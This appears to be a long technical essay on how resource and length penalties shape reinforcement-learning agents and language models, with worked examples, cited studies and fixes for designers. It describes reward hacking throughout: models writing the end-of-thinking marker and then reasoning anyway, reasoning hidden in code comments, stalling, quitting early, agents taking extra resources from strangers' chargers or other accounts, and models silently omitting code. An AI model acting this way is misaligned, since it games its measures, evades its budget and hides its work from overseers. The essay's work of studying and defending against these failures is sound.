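Under this reward, walking is worthwhile only because arriving ends the penalty the agent receives even while standing still. An agent that has never arrived hasn't learned this. It receives that penalty whatever it does, but it can reduce the added penalty for walking by slowing down, and eventually it stops.

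Standing still can even be the best policy. Walking at 1.33 metres per second uses twice as much energy per second as standing, so walking to the goal saves energy only if the time limit is more than twice as long as the walk. With discounting, standing still may be better even if the episode has no time limit. Suppose the goal is 20 metres away, each step lasts 0.1 seconds and γ is 0.99. Walking there uses 67 joules per kilogram, which discounting reduces to about 35, compared with about 22 for standing still forever.

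In the experiments, agents trained on energy alone did stand still. Their average scores in five crowd scenarios were between 450 and 463, where the score is energy used plus a penalty for not arriving, so lower is better. When Kwiatkowski and colleagues added a reward for moving towards the goal, the scores fell to between 67 and 108. They chose the size of this reward so that an agent walking straight to the goal earns

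−(√2.23 − √1.26 × v)²

per second. This is zero at 1.33 metres per second and negative at every other speed. Walking at the right speed is then best at every step, so discounting can't make standing still more attractive.

Adding the energy penalty late did not by itself stop agents from standing still. In one scenario, agents first learned to navigate and were then trained on a reward based on energy alone. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, they soon went back to standing still, but without discounting they kept walking. Adding the penalty late can also preserve bad habits. In a scenario with a moving obstacle, agents that had first learned to navigate rushed in front of it, while those trained on energy and progress from the start waited for it to pass.

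If an agent stands still only because it gets stuck doing so during training, introducing the penalties gradually can be enough to fix the problem. *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes a robot that may ignore its speed commands and stand still because this satisfies several penalties at once. The designers prevented this by starting the penalties at zero and gradually increasing them.

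*Non-conflicting Energy Minimization in Reinforcement Learning based Robot Control* avoids a fixed weight on the energy penalty. At each update, its method changes the policy to save energy only in directions that leave the task reward roughly unchanged. The paper reports average energy savings of 64% compared with policies trained without an energy penalty. The method protects skills the agent already has, but it probably does less for an agent that never succeeds, because that agent earns no task reward to protect.

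### A bonus for very short reasoning

For a language model, doing nothing means answering without reasoning. In *Enhanced LLM Reasoning by Optimizing Reward Functions with Search-Driven Reinforcement Learning*, Ahmadi, Sharif and Banad (2026) had one language model write 50 reward functions and tested each by training a smaller model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, on school mathematics problems. Every training run also used three basic rewards for correct answers and correct formatting. With these alone, the model answered 44% of problems correctly, which corresponds to an F1 score of 0.609. F1 combines two measures of accuracy on a scale from 0 to 1.

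One of the 50 reward functions added a bonus of 5 for a correct answer with at most 30 words of reasoning, and smaller bonuses for correct answers with longer reasoning. It had an F1 of 0.059, the lowest of the 50. The model wrote almost no reasoning and then gave an arbitrary number. Of its 1,319 test answers, 1,270 were wrong, although over 99% were in a readable format.

Ahmadi and colleagues say that the bonus for brevity dominated training before the model had learned to solve any problems. They also group this reward with two other failures as aggressive penalties that lacked a check for correctness. But they describe the bonus as given only for correct answers, so a model that is right 3% of the time rarely receives it.

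The collapse therefore looks more like a point where training gets stuck than the best policy under the reward. It may begin with easy problems, where several of the model's answers are correct and the shortest earns the most reward, so training shortens the model's reasoning in general. Once the reasoning is too short for most problems, the model no longer produces the longer correct answers it would need to learn from.

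Ahmadi and colleagues trained with this reward alone only once, but a run that combined it with four other randomly chosen rewards also collapsed, to an F1 of 0.047. Another failed reward had no gate. It gave 3 for reasoning of 100 to 400 characters, whether or not the answer was right, and −1 otherwise. The model learned to write short, incomplete derivations, and its F1 was 0.172.

In the first of these failures, length and formatting both looked good, and the problem was visible only in accuracy. A designer should therefore plot accuracy separately from total reward and stop the run if accuracy and length fall together. It would also be safer to start with a smaller bonus and introduce it only once the model solves most problems. GRPO's division by the standard deviation can magnify small differences between equally correct answers, so the company Cursor left it out when training the coding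 model described in *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026).

### Ending early

Suppose success pays 10, each step costs 0.1, and the agent can quit at any time for a penalty of 1. If an attempt takes n steps and succeeds with probability p, it is worth

10p − 0.1n

| | Chance of success | Steps | Value of trying | Value of quitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 2% | 100 | −9.8 | −1 |
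| After learning the task | 90% | 40 | 5 | −1 |

At first the agent earns more by quitting than by trying, so it learns to quit. It then gets no more practice and may never acquire the skill that would make trying worthwhile. The reward is sound in that a skilled agent earns more by trying, but a 100-step attempt is better than quitting only if it succeeds more than 90% of the time.

*The AI Wolf Refuses to Play the Game*, from ChinAI, a newsletter of translated Chinese writing about AI, describes a simulated wolf in a game that went viral on the Chinese web. The wolf earned 10 points for catching a sheep, lost 1 for hitting a rock and lost 0.1 for every second that passed. During the first 20,000 rounds of training, it got worse at catching sheep and learned to run into the rock, which ended the round. An immediate crash lost the wolf 1 point, the same as ten seconds of chasing without a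 catch.

One of the game's designers blamed too little training, and the wolf did learn to catch sheep after more training. This is consistent with the rewards, since crashing scored lower than skilful hunting. However, the account is second-hand and gives no success rates, so it isn't clear how the wolf learned to stop crashing.

Rather than rely on luck, a designer can start training with easier tasks. If the sheep starts so close that an attempt takes ten steps, trying is worth −0.8 even at a 2% chance of success, which is better than quitting. The designer can also prevent quitting for a while. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) concerns an agent that chooses a series of experiments and decides when to stop. Early in training, it chooses poor experiments, learns little from them and underestimates the value of continuing. The training program therefore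 overrides many of its early decisions to stop, then gradually overrides fewer.

Raising the penalty for quitting also works, but the penalty must exceed 9.8 to make quitting worse than the first clumsy attempts. An agent that discovers halfway through that its task is impossible would then carry on for the other 50 steps, losing 5 in reward, to avoid a penalty of nearly 10.

If quitting carries no penalty and the task's rewards never outweigh its penalties, even a well-trained agent will quit. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) proves a general version of this for an ideal agent that knows exactly how its environment works. Termination counts as a reward of zero. If rewards are never positive, zero is the best available, so the agent takes any action that is certain to end its existence; if rewards are never negative, zero is the worst, so it avoids such actions.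 Adding the same constant to every step's reward can therefore reverse the agent's behaviour when the agent controls how long a run lasts, but it changes nothing in runs of fixed length.

*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) found both effects in agents trained by imitation, whose reward at each step depended on how closely they resembled an expert. Agents whose rewards were always positive ran to the time limit in every environment and failed to learn the task. Negative rewards worked well where completing the task was the only way to end a run. In an environment where runs could also end in other ways, negative rewards led to shorter runs and a lower success rate than neutral rewards, which favour neither long nor short runs.

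A charge per step is safest when a run can end only in success. If runs can end in other ways, the designer should log how each one ends. A rising share of crashes or early exits shows that the agent is ending runs to avoid the charge. Average consumption alone would look like progress, because it falls when runs are cut short.

### Stalling

Conversely, an agent can gain by prolonging the run when time carries no penalty or every step earns a reward. The DoubleBee robot's reward for unused steps was meant to prevent this.

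*Reward Shaping* (2026), a developer's account of training an agent to play the card game *Slay the Spire 2*, gives a small example. The agent's second reward function subtracted points for lost health and added points for killing enemies. Enemies attack when the player ends a turn, so the agent put off ending turns by playing every card it held, including useless ones. Fights that take a reasonable player five or six turns lasted more than 40. The agent lost less health per turn than a normal player but often lost the fight as the damage added up.

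The developer noticed the problem in the graph of episode length, which first rose slowly and then jumped. It wasn't visible in the win rate, which had risen from almost nothing to between 40% and 50%. The third reward function subtracted 0.01 for every turn and gave a large reward for winning, which increased with the amount of health left. Fights then took four to eight turns, and the agent won 70% to 85% of them.

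The turn penalty was only part of this fix, and the reward for winning, which the second version didn't have, may have mattered more. The turn penalty adds up to 0.40 over a 40-turn fight and 0.06 over a six-turn fight, a difference equal to the penalty for losing 17% of the agent's health. But it applies only when a turn ends, so it doesn't discourage the agent from playing useless cards within a turn.

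OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes the best-known example of an agent that never finishes its task. The agent was trained on a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the course. It circled in a lagoon instead of finishing the race, hitting the same three targets each time they reappeared. On average, it scored 20% more than human players.

Agents can also stall by taking detours. Kwiatkowski and colleagues discuss an earlier reward function that rewarded agents for moving at close to the preferred speed in any direction. Agents took a longer route at full speed when they should have slowed down.

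A language model can exploit a reward for longer responses by repeating itself. *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) used a reward that encouraged longer responses when the model was getting few answers right. On hard questions, the model lengthened its responses by repeating text instead of finding solutions. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests that it was trying fewer approaches. A penalty on repeated phrases reduced the problem, and it worked best when applied to the repeated tokens instead of the whole response.

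A repetition penalty discourages only one way of filling time. A penalty on time or length discourages more of them, provided it is larger than the reward the agent can get by delaying. For the boat circling the lagoon, the penalty for each lap must exceed the reward for hitting three targets.

### Moving the cost

A resource penalty applies only to measured use, so an agent can reduce it by moving work to where it isn't measured. Language models have done this with reasoning. Hybrid reasoning models can either think at length before answering or answer directly, and some training methods in effect penalize thinking by giving a larger reward for a correct direct answer. These methods use a crude test that counts a response as direct if it begins with the marker that normally ends the thinking section, so a model can output the marker first and then reason in its answer.

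*Thinking-Based Non-Thinking* (Gan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that models learn to write the marker that ends thinking and then think anyway. Their supposedly direct answers contain words such as "Wait" and "Alternatively", and sometimes a second copy of the marker where the thinking actually ends. Gan and colleagues measured average lengths on the 2024 AIME problems for models trained with different safeguards.

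| Safeguard in training | Direct answers | Thinking answers | Share answered directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (AutoThink, first stage) | 10,845 tokens | 11,976 tokens | 22.8% |
| One length limit for all questions (AdaptThink) | 4,076 | 11,137 | 44.2% |
| A separate limit for each question (Gan and colleagues) | 995 | 8,633 | 1.7% |

Without a safeguard, direct answers were almost as long as thinking ones. A single length limit helped only partly, because a limit high enough for a full solution to a hard problem also leaves room for hidden reasoning on an easy one.

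Gan and colleagues limit the length of direct answers to each question, using the model's own thinking responses to set the limit. Each thinking response ends with a written solution, which should contain no further exploration, so its length indicates how long a direct answer needs to be. The limit is twice the average length of these solutions. A direct answer within the limit scores 2 if correct and −1 if wrong, and one over the limit scores −2 either way. A thinking response scores 1 if correct and 0 if wrong.

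Across five sets of mathematics problems, average response length fell from 12,736 tokens before training to 5,893, and accuracy rose from 37.0% to 41.0%. Telltale words appeared in fewer than 10% of the remaining direct answers on every set. The model seldom answered AIME problems directly, so the average of 995 tokens for those answers comes from very few responses.

*Composer 2 Technical Report* notes that Cursor's coding model began to leave long chains of thought in code comments during training. The model's length penalty is a weighted sum covering thinking, tool calls, tool output and final messages, as well as the number of calls and turns. The report doesn't link the comments to the penalty, so this may not have been an exploit. But if a token of code has less weight than a token of thinking, moving reasoning into comments would still reduce the penalty.

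An agent can also reduce its penalties by delaying them. In *Advanced Skills by Learning Locomotion and Local Navigation End-to-End*, Rudin, Hoeller and colleagues (2022) trained a four-legged robot to reach a target by the end of a six-second episode and penalized effort along the way. Discounting makes later penalties smaller, so the robot learned to wait and then run to the target at the last moment.

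Discounting can lead an agent to waste energy. Suppose a robot can either walk for 250 steps at a penalty of 0.1 per step, or wait for 200 steps without penalty and then run for 50 at a penalty of 1 per step. Running uses twice as much energy, 50 units instead of 25. But with γ = 0.99, the discounted penalty is 5.3 for running and 9.2 for walking, so the penalty favors running.

Rudin and colleagues fixed this with a penalty for standing almost still while more than half a metre from the target. They also found that a robot can avoid the consequences of a movement if they come after the episode ends. The reward for reaching the target had to last long enough to make the robot stop there in a stable position. Otherwise it learned to jump or lean towards the target just before time ran out. In simulation the episode ended before the fall, but a real robot would have crashed.

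An agent might also shift work to another agent. If the delivery robot could hand parcels to a second robot whose energy use doesn't count, its own penalty would fall even if the second robot took a longer route. The same applies to a language model that can call another model. Designers can prevent this by penalizing all the resources used to complete the task, regardless of which agent or tool uses them or when.

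To detect consumption that an agent has shifted outside the training meter, the designer needs a total measured independently of that meter, such as the electricity drawn at the depot or the provider's invoice. If metered consumption falls by 40% but the invoice falls by only 5%, most of the apparent saving is probably consumption that the meter no longer records.

### Enlarging the supply

When a budget limits what an agent can do, each extra unit of the resource is worth its shadow price, so the agent has a reason to obtain more as well as to use less.

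The delivery robot is 20 Wh short of the energy for all four jobs, and the job it has to skip is worth 3. If it passes a house with a 120 W charger outside, it can charge the missing 20 Wh in ten minutes. At 6 units of reward an hour, that time is worth 1, so the robot gains 2 by stopping. It gains the same amount whether the charger belongs to the robot's owner or to a stranger, because the reward doesn't depend on who owns it. Similarly, a software agent with a binding limit on paid searches would gain from a higher limit, a second account or another user's allowance.

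This is an argument about what the objective favours, not evidence that agents behave this way. An agent can learn only from actions it tries, so a robot that never encounters a stranger's charger in training may never learn to use one. The incentive also disappears when the budget is more than the agent needs.

When resource use is penalised but there is no budget, an agent has no incentive to collect supplies, because the penalty depends only on how much it uses. It can still gain by making the meter read lower. If the meter subtracts braking energy from the total, simulator errors that let a robot appear to absorb more energy than it uses can even turn the penalty into a reward. *Legged Locomotion in Challenging Terrains using Egocentric Vision* (2022) penalises the absolute value of mechanical work to prevent this, as a precaution rather than in response to a reported exploit.

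Budgets based on past consumption also encourage waste. Suppose the robot's allowance next month equals its consumption this month, and energy will be worth 0.2 per Wh next month. Wasting 10 Wh now would raise next month's reward by 2, so an agent trained on the return over both months would have a reason to waste energy whenever it had some to spare. The per-question limit that Gan and colleagues use has a similar weakness in principle, since a model that wrote longer solutions after thinking would have more room for hidden reasoning in its direct answers.

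The designer can remove much of the incentive for unauthorised charging by limiting the robot's total consumption instead of its battery charge. If the robot may use 100 Wh a day from any source, taking another 20 Wh from a stranger's charger doesn't let it do another job. If the robot is supposed to recharge, the program can raise the allowance only for energy from approved chargers. The budget and the meter should be outside the agent's control, so that a software agent can't edit its limit or reset its count. A penalty for unauthorised charging is less reliable because it works only while it exceeds the gain, which rises when energy is scarce.

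The designer can test whether these measures work in simulation by placing an unauthorised charger on the route and running the trained robot with energy budgets from generous to tight. If the robot uses the charger more often as the budget shrinks, it has learned to evade the limit by taking extra energy.

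## What agents neglect in order to save resources

An agent can save resources in ways that go against its owner's interests without exploiting a flaw in the meter or the reward. When resource use is penalized, an activity raises the agent's total reward only if it brings in more than the penalty takes away, so activities that bring no reward are the easiest to drop. The agent may neglect checking, care over rare cases, explanation and robustness because their benefits often appear only in unusual runs or after the run is over.

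### The price of an address check

Suppose the delivery robot can use its camera to confirm an address before it leaves a parcel. The check uses 1 Wh. The robot stops at the wrong house one time in a hundred, and a parcel left there costs the owner 30 units in refunds and complaints, so the check is worth 0.3 units on average.

If the reward counts any parcel left at a door as a delivery, the robot earns nothing for checking that the delivery is correct. Without an energy penalty, it has no reason to stop checking, and may continue if it first learned by imitating a human operator. With any positive penalty weight λ, it scores higher by skipping the check. If the reward subtracts 30 for each misdelivered parcel, the robot keeps checking as long as λ is below 0.3 per Wh.

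Lowering the weight on a resource penalty can therefore preserve only behavior that the reward already includes. DoubleBee climbed better with a lower energy weight because its reward included climbing. If a reward doesn't include checking an address, an agent that skips the check to save resources would still skip it at any positive weight.

A budget has the same effect without an explicit penalty, since the energy used for the check could earn reward elsewhere. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) prove a general version of this in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In their model, the owner values several attributes of the world that compete for limited resources, and the agent's objective includes only some of them. If the agent's optimisation settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were any higher, the agent could lower it and use the freed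 resources to raise an attribute in its objective.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that neglecting an attribute the reward omits isn't always harmful. For example, an owner loses little if a robot stops polishing its casing. But they also give conditions under which the owner's loss has no limit, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. In their example, a system recommends content to maximise advertising revenue and engagement quality, but its objective omits content diversity and community well-being. The owner's total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls, so an early improvement doesn't show that the objective is safe to keep optimising.

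Training stops well short of perfect optimisation, and a neural network may keep behaviours that earn it no reward. Experiments are needed to find out how much of this behaviour a penalty removes in practice.

### Trading accuracy for tokens

Even a quality that the reward includes can suffer if it has little weight compared with the resource. In *Selective Latent Thinking*, Xie, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.2-1B with GRPO on a linear length penalty, as a comparison for their own method. The reward was 1 for a correct answer minus 0.005 per token. The last column shows the average reward, calculated from the accuracy and length they report on four sets of school mathematics problems.

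| Test set | Accuracy, before → after 50 steps | Mean tokens | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 53.9% → 35.6% | 78.4 → 29.4 | 0.147 → 0.209 |
| GSM-Hard | 15.3% → 8.1% | 97.3 → 39.5 | −0.334 → −0.117 |
| SVAMP | 64.3% → 54.3% | 40.1 → 16.6 | 0.443 → 0.460 |
| MultiArith | 97.8% → 83.9% | 41.3 → 17.7 | 0.772 → 0.751 |

The last column is calculated from the published averages; Xie and colleagues do not report it. For GSM8K, it is 0.539 − 0.005 × 78.4 = 0.147 before training and 0.356 − 0.005 × 29.4 = 0.209 afterwards. The model's accuracy fell by 0.183, but its token penalty fell by 0.245, so it improved on the measure it was trained on even though it now got almost two-thirds of the problems wrong. The calculation leaves out a separate training penalty for drifting away from the original model.

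With a penalty of 0.005 per token, 200 tokens cancel the reward for a correct answer, and saving one token offsets a loss of half a percentage point in accuracy. Few people who wanted a mathematics model would knowingly accept that trade.

On MultiArith, the easiest set, accuracy after 30 steps was 92.2% with 27.7 tokens, for an average reward of 0.784. Over the next 20 steps, the average reward fell even with this token penalty, because the loss in accuracy outweighed the saving in tokens. GRPO's rescaling may be responsible, since it magnifies the penalty on problems that the model always solves.

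On GSM-Hard, the average reward stayed negative, so the model would have scored higher by guessing immediately. A success gate, which applies the length penalty only to correct answers, removes that incentive. Xie and colleagues' own method uses this gate and doubles the penalty per token. It can also replace stretches of reasoning with single vectors that each stand for several tokens. Reinforcement learning with this reward raised the method's GSM8K accuracy from 43.7% to 46.5% at nearly the same reasoning length. The method started from much shorter reasoning, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the gate.

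### Which parts of the reasoning disappear

A length penalty may change how a model reasons even when its accuracy does not fall. Xiang and colleagues counted phrases that mark different activities, such as "verify" for checking and "wait" for backtracking, in five responses to each of 500 problems. With their adaptive length penalty, responses were 49% as long as before. If the model had shortened everything equally, each count would also have fallen to about 49% of its previous value.

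| Activity | Phrases per response | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|
| Exploring an idea | 82.9 → 43.2 | 52% |
| Repetition | 269.3 → 125.9 | 47% |
| Planning | 24 → 10.8 | 45% |
| Backtracking | 34.9 → 13.3 | 38% |
| Checking | 7.1 → 2.4 | 34% |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that the penalty removes redundant exploration and repetitive checking while preserving structured problem-solving. The percentages only partly fit this description. Repetition, the most obvious waste, fell by roughly the same percentage as length, while checking and backtracking fell by more.

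*Leash* (2025), which uses a multiplier to enforce a target length, found a more even reduction. Expressions such as "recheck" fell from 9.38 per response to 3.62, then rose slightly to 3.69, while average length fell from 16,900 tokens to 6,200. Both ended at somewhat under 40% of their starting values. The paper interprets this as evidence that the model cut excessive checking and kept the necessary checking.

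Counting the phrases that signal rechecking doesn't show whether the penalty removes only redundant checks. A model that rechecks a correct sum four times can safely drop three of the checks, but the count would fall by the same amount if it dropped three that would have caught mistakes. A more direct test is to insert an error partway through the reasoning and measure how often the model corrects it, with and without the penalty.

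### Shortcuts that the mathematics score misses

Two researchers looked for side effects more broadly by training Qwen3-4B on 2,400 mathematics problems with a length penalty on correct answers only. They took the formula from Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*. A wrong answer earns 0, and a correct one of n tokens earns

1 − α × σ((n − m)/s)

where m and s are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of correct answers to the same problem, and σ is a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. At α = 0.4, a correct answer of average length earns 0.8, one that is a standard deviation longer earns 0.71, and none earns less than 0.6. A long correct answer is always better than a wrong one.

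Accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems showed no clear decline during training, and the changes appeared on other tasks. However, the AIME test used only one attempt per problem at each checkpoint, so it could have missed a small decline.

In one of these, the model had to count the spelling mistakes in a 2,500-token text that contained a single error. The original model was right in 94% of 100 attempts, usually by going through the text word by word. After 100 training steps at α = 0.4, it was right in 84%. The drop is about 2.3 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely but possible explanation. Some of the drop could also come from mathematics training in general, because the comparison was with the untrained model. In half of the failures, the model checked whole paragraphs at a time from the start and found no mistakes. Telling it to work step by step brought back the word-by-word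 method, which suggests that the model could still use this method but had become less likely to do so unprompted.

Another task was to move one method out of a class and return the complete code. The researchers tested the model whose outputs they had shortened most, with 60 further training steps at α = 0.6, and ran it 50 times on each problem. Its success rate dropped sharply on two problems. The model wrote the new function correctly but often copied the class only up to the place where the method had been, leaving out everything below. When the researchers reordered the code so that a later method also needed a change, performance recovered fully.

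They describe this as a mild kind of laziness, because the model made every change that required thought and skipped only the copying. A user might judge it more harshly, since replacing the old file with the model's answer would delete working code. A second language model that read the first model's reasoning couldn't detect the omission in advance, because the first model never mentioned it.

The researchers also sent 2,500 requests for help with fraud or deception to three models, comparing each penalised model with one trained the same way without the penalty. Blunt refusals rose by roughly 5 percentage points in Qwen3-4B, 8 in a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and 3 in Nemotron-Nano-8B. Users mostly lost explanations, because refusals that gave reasons became rarer while the total share of requests refused changed little. The direction of that small change varied by model.

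On 100 ordinary chat requests, rates of confident falsehoods, confusion, rudeness, and too much or too little information were similar, as judged by a language model. A sample of that size would reveal only large changes. The researchers concluded that none of the side effects was critically bad. That is fair for their tests, which covered small models and a penalty that protects correct answers, but the tests provide little evidence about harsher penalties, such as the one applied to Llama-3.2-1B.

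### Whether shorter reasoning discloses less

People who oversee a language model often read its reasoning to find out why it gave an answer. A length penalty could make this harder, because accurately reporting what influenced the model takes tokens and earns no reward, so the model might leave it out.

*Length Penalties Make Chain-of-Thought Less Monitorable* (Little, 2026) found that shorter reasoning less often disclosed what had influenced the answer. The researchers who trained Qwen3-4B found the opposite. They gave models 5,000 multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours a certain option. In cases where the model switched to the hinted option, the more a penalty had shortened its reasoning, the more often the reasoning gave the hint as a reason for the answer. In the most strongly penalised model, about 59% of this increase remained after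 controlling for response length.

Studies disagree partly because they define disclosure differently. Arora and Zanette searched the reasoning for words such as "Stanford" and "professor", and found that a length penalty made them rarer. The Qwen3-4B researchers closely reproduced that result on the same models. But a keyword search also counts reasoning that mentions the professor and then claims to ignore the advice. When the Qwen3-4B researchers counted only reasoning that said the answer depended on the hint, disclosure rose with the penalty. Designers who rely on reading the reasoning should therefore test for the kind of disclosure overseers need, on the model they will use.

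### Safety and honesty after shortening

In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested methods for shortening a model's output, ranging from reinforcement learning to an instruction to be concise. They compared each shortened version with the original model on harmful requests, questions that the supplied text can't answer, and questions in 29 languages. One method, L1, trains a model to match a requested length by penalizing the difference between that length and the actual one.

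| Qwen3-8B | Original | L1 |
|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 68.8% | 58.8% |
| Harmful multi-step tasks completed | 55.5% | 61.7% |
| Unanswerable questions recognised | 75.8% | 79.0% |
| Multilingual accuracy | 65.9% | 68.2% |

The 10-point fall in safe responses, measured on 400 requests, is unlikely to be due to chance. The rise in completed harmful tasks is less certain because it comes from only 176 tasks. In a smaller model, DeepScaleR-1.5B, L1 barely changed the response to harmful requests, but the share of unanswerable questions that the model recognised fell from 51.0% to 34.6%.

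Zeng and colleagues suggest that training may overwrite what the model learned about safety, or that reasoning helps it notice when a request is harmful. They can't separate the effect of the length penalty from that of the rest of the training, because they didn't train a model in the same way without the penalty. Telling Qwen3-8B to be concise also lowered its share of safe responses to 63.0%, but shorter answers can't explain that drop, because its answers to the same requests grew from 682 tokens to 880.

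The same results show how a single score can hide a loss. Zeng and colleagues combine quality and length in an efficiency score, where a score above 1 is a net gain. L1 scores 1.39 on languages and 1.29 on unanswerable questions, but only 0.81 on harmful requests. Its average of 1.16 still looks like an improvement. They therefore recommend reporting each quality separately, alongside the plain change in percentage points.

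### When the extra reasoning is waste

Longer reasoning can also reduce accuracy. Nohara and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Base with and without an adaptive length penalty. On the 2024 AIME problems, the best penalised version scored 24.7% using about 6,600 tokens, while the version without the penalty scored 19.5% using over 12,000. They also found that accuracy on two sets of programming problems peaked at an intermediate length.

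Arora and Zanette shortened a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model's responses most on the easiest problems. On GSM8K, responses were about 50% shorter with similar accuracy. On the harder MATH problems, they were 30% shorter and accuracy fell by 1 percentage point. On the still harder 2024 AIME problems, they were 16% shorter and accuracy rose slightly.

He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *To Think or Not to Think*, studied which questions have an accuracy that depends on response length. They sampled many answers from three Qwen3 models and grouped the questions by how often each model was right. Accuracy was high at almost any length on questions with a success rate above 75%, and low at any length on those at 25% or below. Length mattered mainly for the questions in between, where accuracy was highest for responses about as long as the average correct one, or slightly shorter.

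This doesn't prove that shortening a long response would fix it, since a model may write more because it is already failing to solve the problem. He and colleagues therefore also trained Qwen3-1.7B with a length penalty. As its responses shortened, its accuracy rose on many questions that it had previously solved 25% to 50% of the time. Part of that gain may be regression to the mean. If the model's accuracy on a question was low through bad luck, it tends to be higher on the next test, whatever the training.

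The savings may not last. When He and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a length penalty on every answer, right or wrong, the average length fell at first and then rose again, mostly because wrong answers grew longer. They suspect that the continued penalty damaged the model's ability to finish a solution.

### Losses that an average hides

Suppose 95% of the questions a model receives are easy and 5% are hard. If its accuracy on the hard ones falls from 60% to 40%, its overall accuracy falls by only 1 percentage point. A designer could accept that loss for a 30% saving in tokens without knowing that the model now fails most of the hard questions, which are the ones people needed it for.

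Designers can group test questions by the original model's success rate and report accuracy and answer length for each group. To avoid regression to the mean, they should form the groups from one set of the original model's answers and measure its baseline on another. A control model with the same training but no penalty shows which changes come from the penalty.

Rare cases need a separate test. If one address in a hundred is wrong, only about one in 100 ordinary deliveries will show whether the robot still checks addresses. A test with 100 deliberately wrong addresses would clearly show a fall in the detection rate from 95% to 80%. Ordinary operation would take about 10,000 deliveries to provide as many wrong addresses.

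### Rewarding the neglected quality

The most direct fix is to add the neglected quality to the reward, as with the penalty of 30 for a misdelivered parcel. Rewarding the result is safer than rewarding the activity. A bonus for each check would lead the robot to photograph the same door repeatedly, and a bonus for the word "verify" would lead a model to fill its reasoning with that word. For the programming task, a test that every original method is still present would lower the reward when the model omits one.

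Zeng and colleagues applied a version of this to language models. From existing collections of human and AI preferences, they kept pairs in which the better response was also the shorter one, and trained models to prefer it. Qwen3-8B's reasoning became 19.3% shorter, while its accuracy on GSM8K and MATH-500 changed by no more than half a point. The share of safe responses to harmful requests fell by 3.8 points, which could be chance, compared with 10 points for L1. Reasoning shrank less than with harsher methods, and the model wrote slightly more than before on the two AIME sets.

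A designer can't list every quality that matters in advance. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that, in theory, an owner can gain by revising an incomplete objective as conditions change, even when leaving it fixed would eventually cause a loss. A designer can apply this by testing for neglected qualities during training and changing the reward when one starts to fall.

### Setting a floor

If a quality has a clear minimum, a constraint can protect it. *Concise Reasoning in the Lens of Lagrangian Optimization* (2025) makes length the quantity to minimise, subject to a floor on performance:

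minimise L subject to R ≥ C

where L is the length budget for a question, R is the expected reward within that budget and C is the floor. While the model meets the floor, the program keeps reducing L. If performance drops below the floor, a multiplier gives it more weight. Girgis and colleagues reversed the usual roles of accuracy and length in a similar way.

A floor on average accuracy still allows an agent to neglect hard questions. In the example with 95% easy questions, an agent can meet a 90% floor with 93% accuracy on the easy questions and 33% on the hard ones. Separate floors for each group prevent this, though each group needs enough test questions to measure its accuracy.

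A floor also has to measure the behavior the designer wants to preserve. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues let a model either write out its reasoning tokens or replace two or three of them with a single block, and set a floor of 73% on the share of its reasoning steps that were blocks. The final share was 67%, compared with 17% in a run without a floor. The floor kept the model using blocks, but during the phase with the floor, blocks that replaced three tokens fell from 44.5% of steps to 9.0%, while blocks that replaced two rose from 30.2% to 57.8%. This shift did no harm here, but a floor on the number of safety checks could similarly lead an agent to perform many superficial ones.

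### Exempting what should not be charged

A designer can also exempt essential work from the penalty. Exempting the energy the robot's camera uses removes the direct gain from skipping the address check, but adds no reward for doing it. The camera still drains the battery, so the robot has an incentive to skip the check when energy is scarce. If a check must always happen, a rule is more dependable, such as one that keeps the parcel compartment closed until the camera has confirmed the address. The day's plan then has to reserve energy for the check.

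Exempting a language model's safety checks from the penalty is harder, because the program has to recognise which tokens belong to them. The model may also move its other reasoning into the exempt section, just as models have moved reasoning into direct answers. A cap on the exempt section limits how much it can move.

Other exemptions depend on the question. *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026) penalizes only responses that come close to the maximum length, and scales the penalty on correct ones by the solve rate, as the adaptive length penalty does. Long wrong answers always receive the full penalty, so on a problem that the model rarely solves, it can still increase its reward by giving a shorter wrong answer.

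*On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning* (2026) describes a stricter "mastery-gated" penalty, which applies only when every sampled answer to a question is correct. If even one of 16 answers is wrong, the question incurs no penalty. This protects reasoning on questions the model is unsure about, but it limits the penalty to groups where GRPO magnifies small penalties, so even a modest weight can remove too much reasoning there.

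He and colleagues penalize or reward length depending on the question. For each question, they compare the accuracy of the shorter half of the sampled answers with that of the longer half. Length reduces the reward if the shorter half is more accurate, increases it if the longer half is, and has no effect if they tie. Accuracy on a set of 2026 competition problems was up to 4 points higher than with ordinary GRPO, and Qwen3-4B used 37% fewer tokens on average than before training. With small samples, one lucky answer can determine whether length is penalized or rewarded. When every answer is correct, the halves always tie, so the method doesn't directly encourage shorter answers to questions the model has already mastered.

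## Wrong prices and wrong forecasts of consumption

An objective designed to reward the right behaviour can still work badly if its numbers are wrong. The penalty weight may no longer reflect the resource's value, the meter may no longer measure consumption accurately, or the consumption forecasts may be too high or too low.

| What is wrong | Usual symptom | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty weight | Supply left unused while the agent turns down useful jobs, or a supply that runs out before the period ends | Compare the jobs it declined with the supply left over |
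| Meter | A steady gap between metered and real use | Compare the meter with the battery or the invoice |
| Forecast | Use exceeds the stated upper bounds too often, or never | Count how often the bounds hold |

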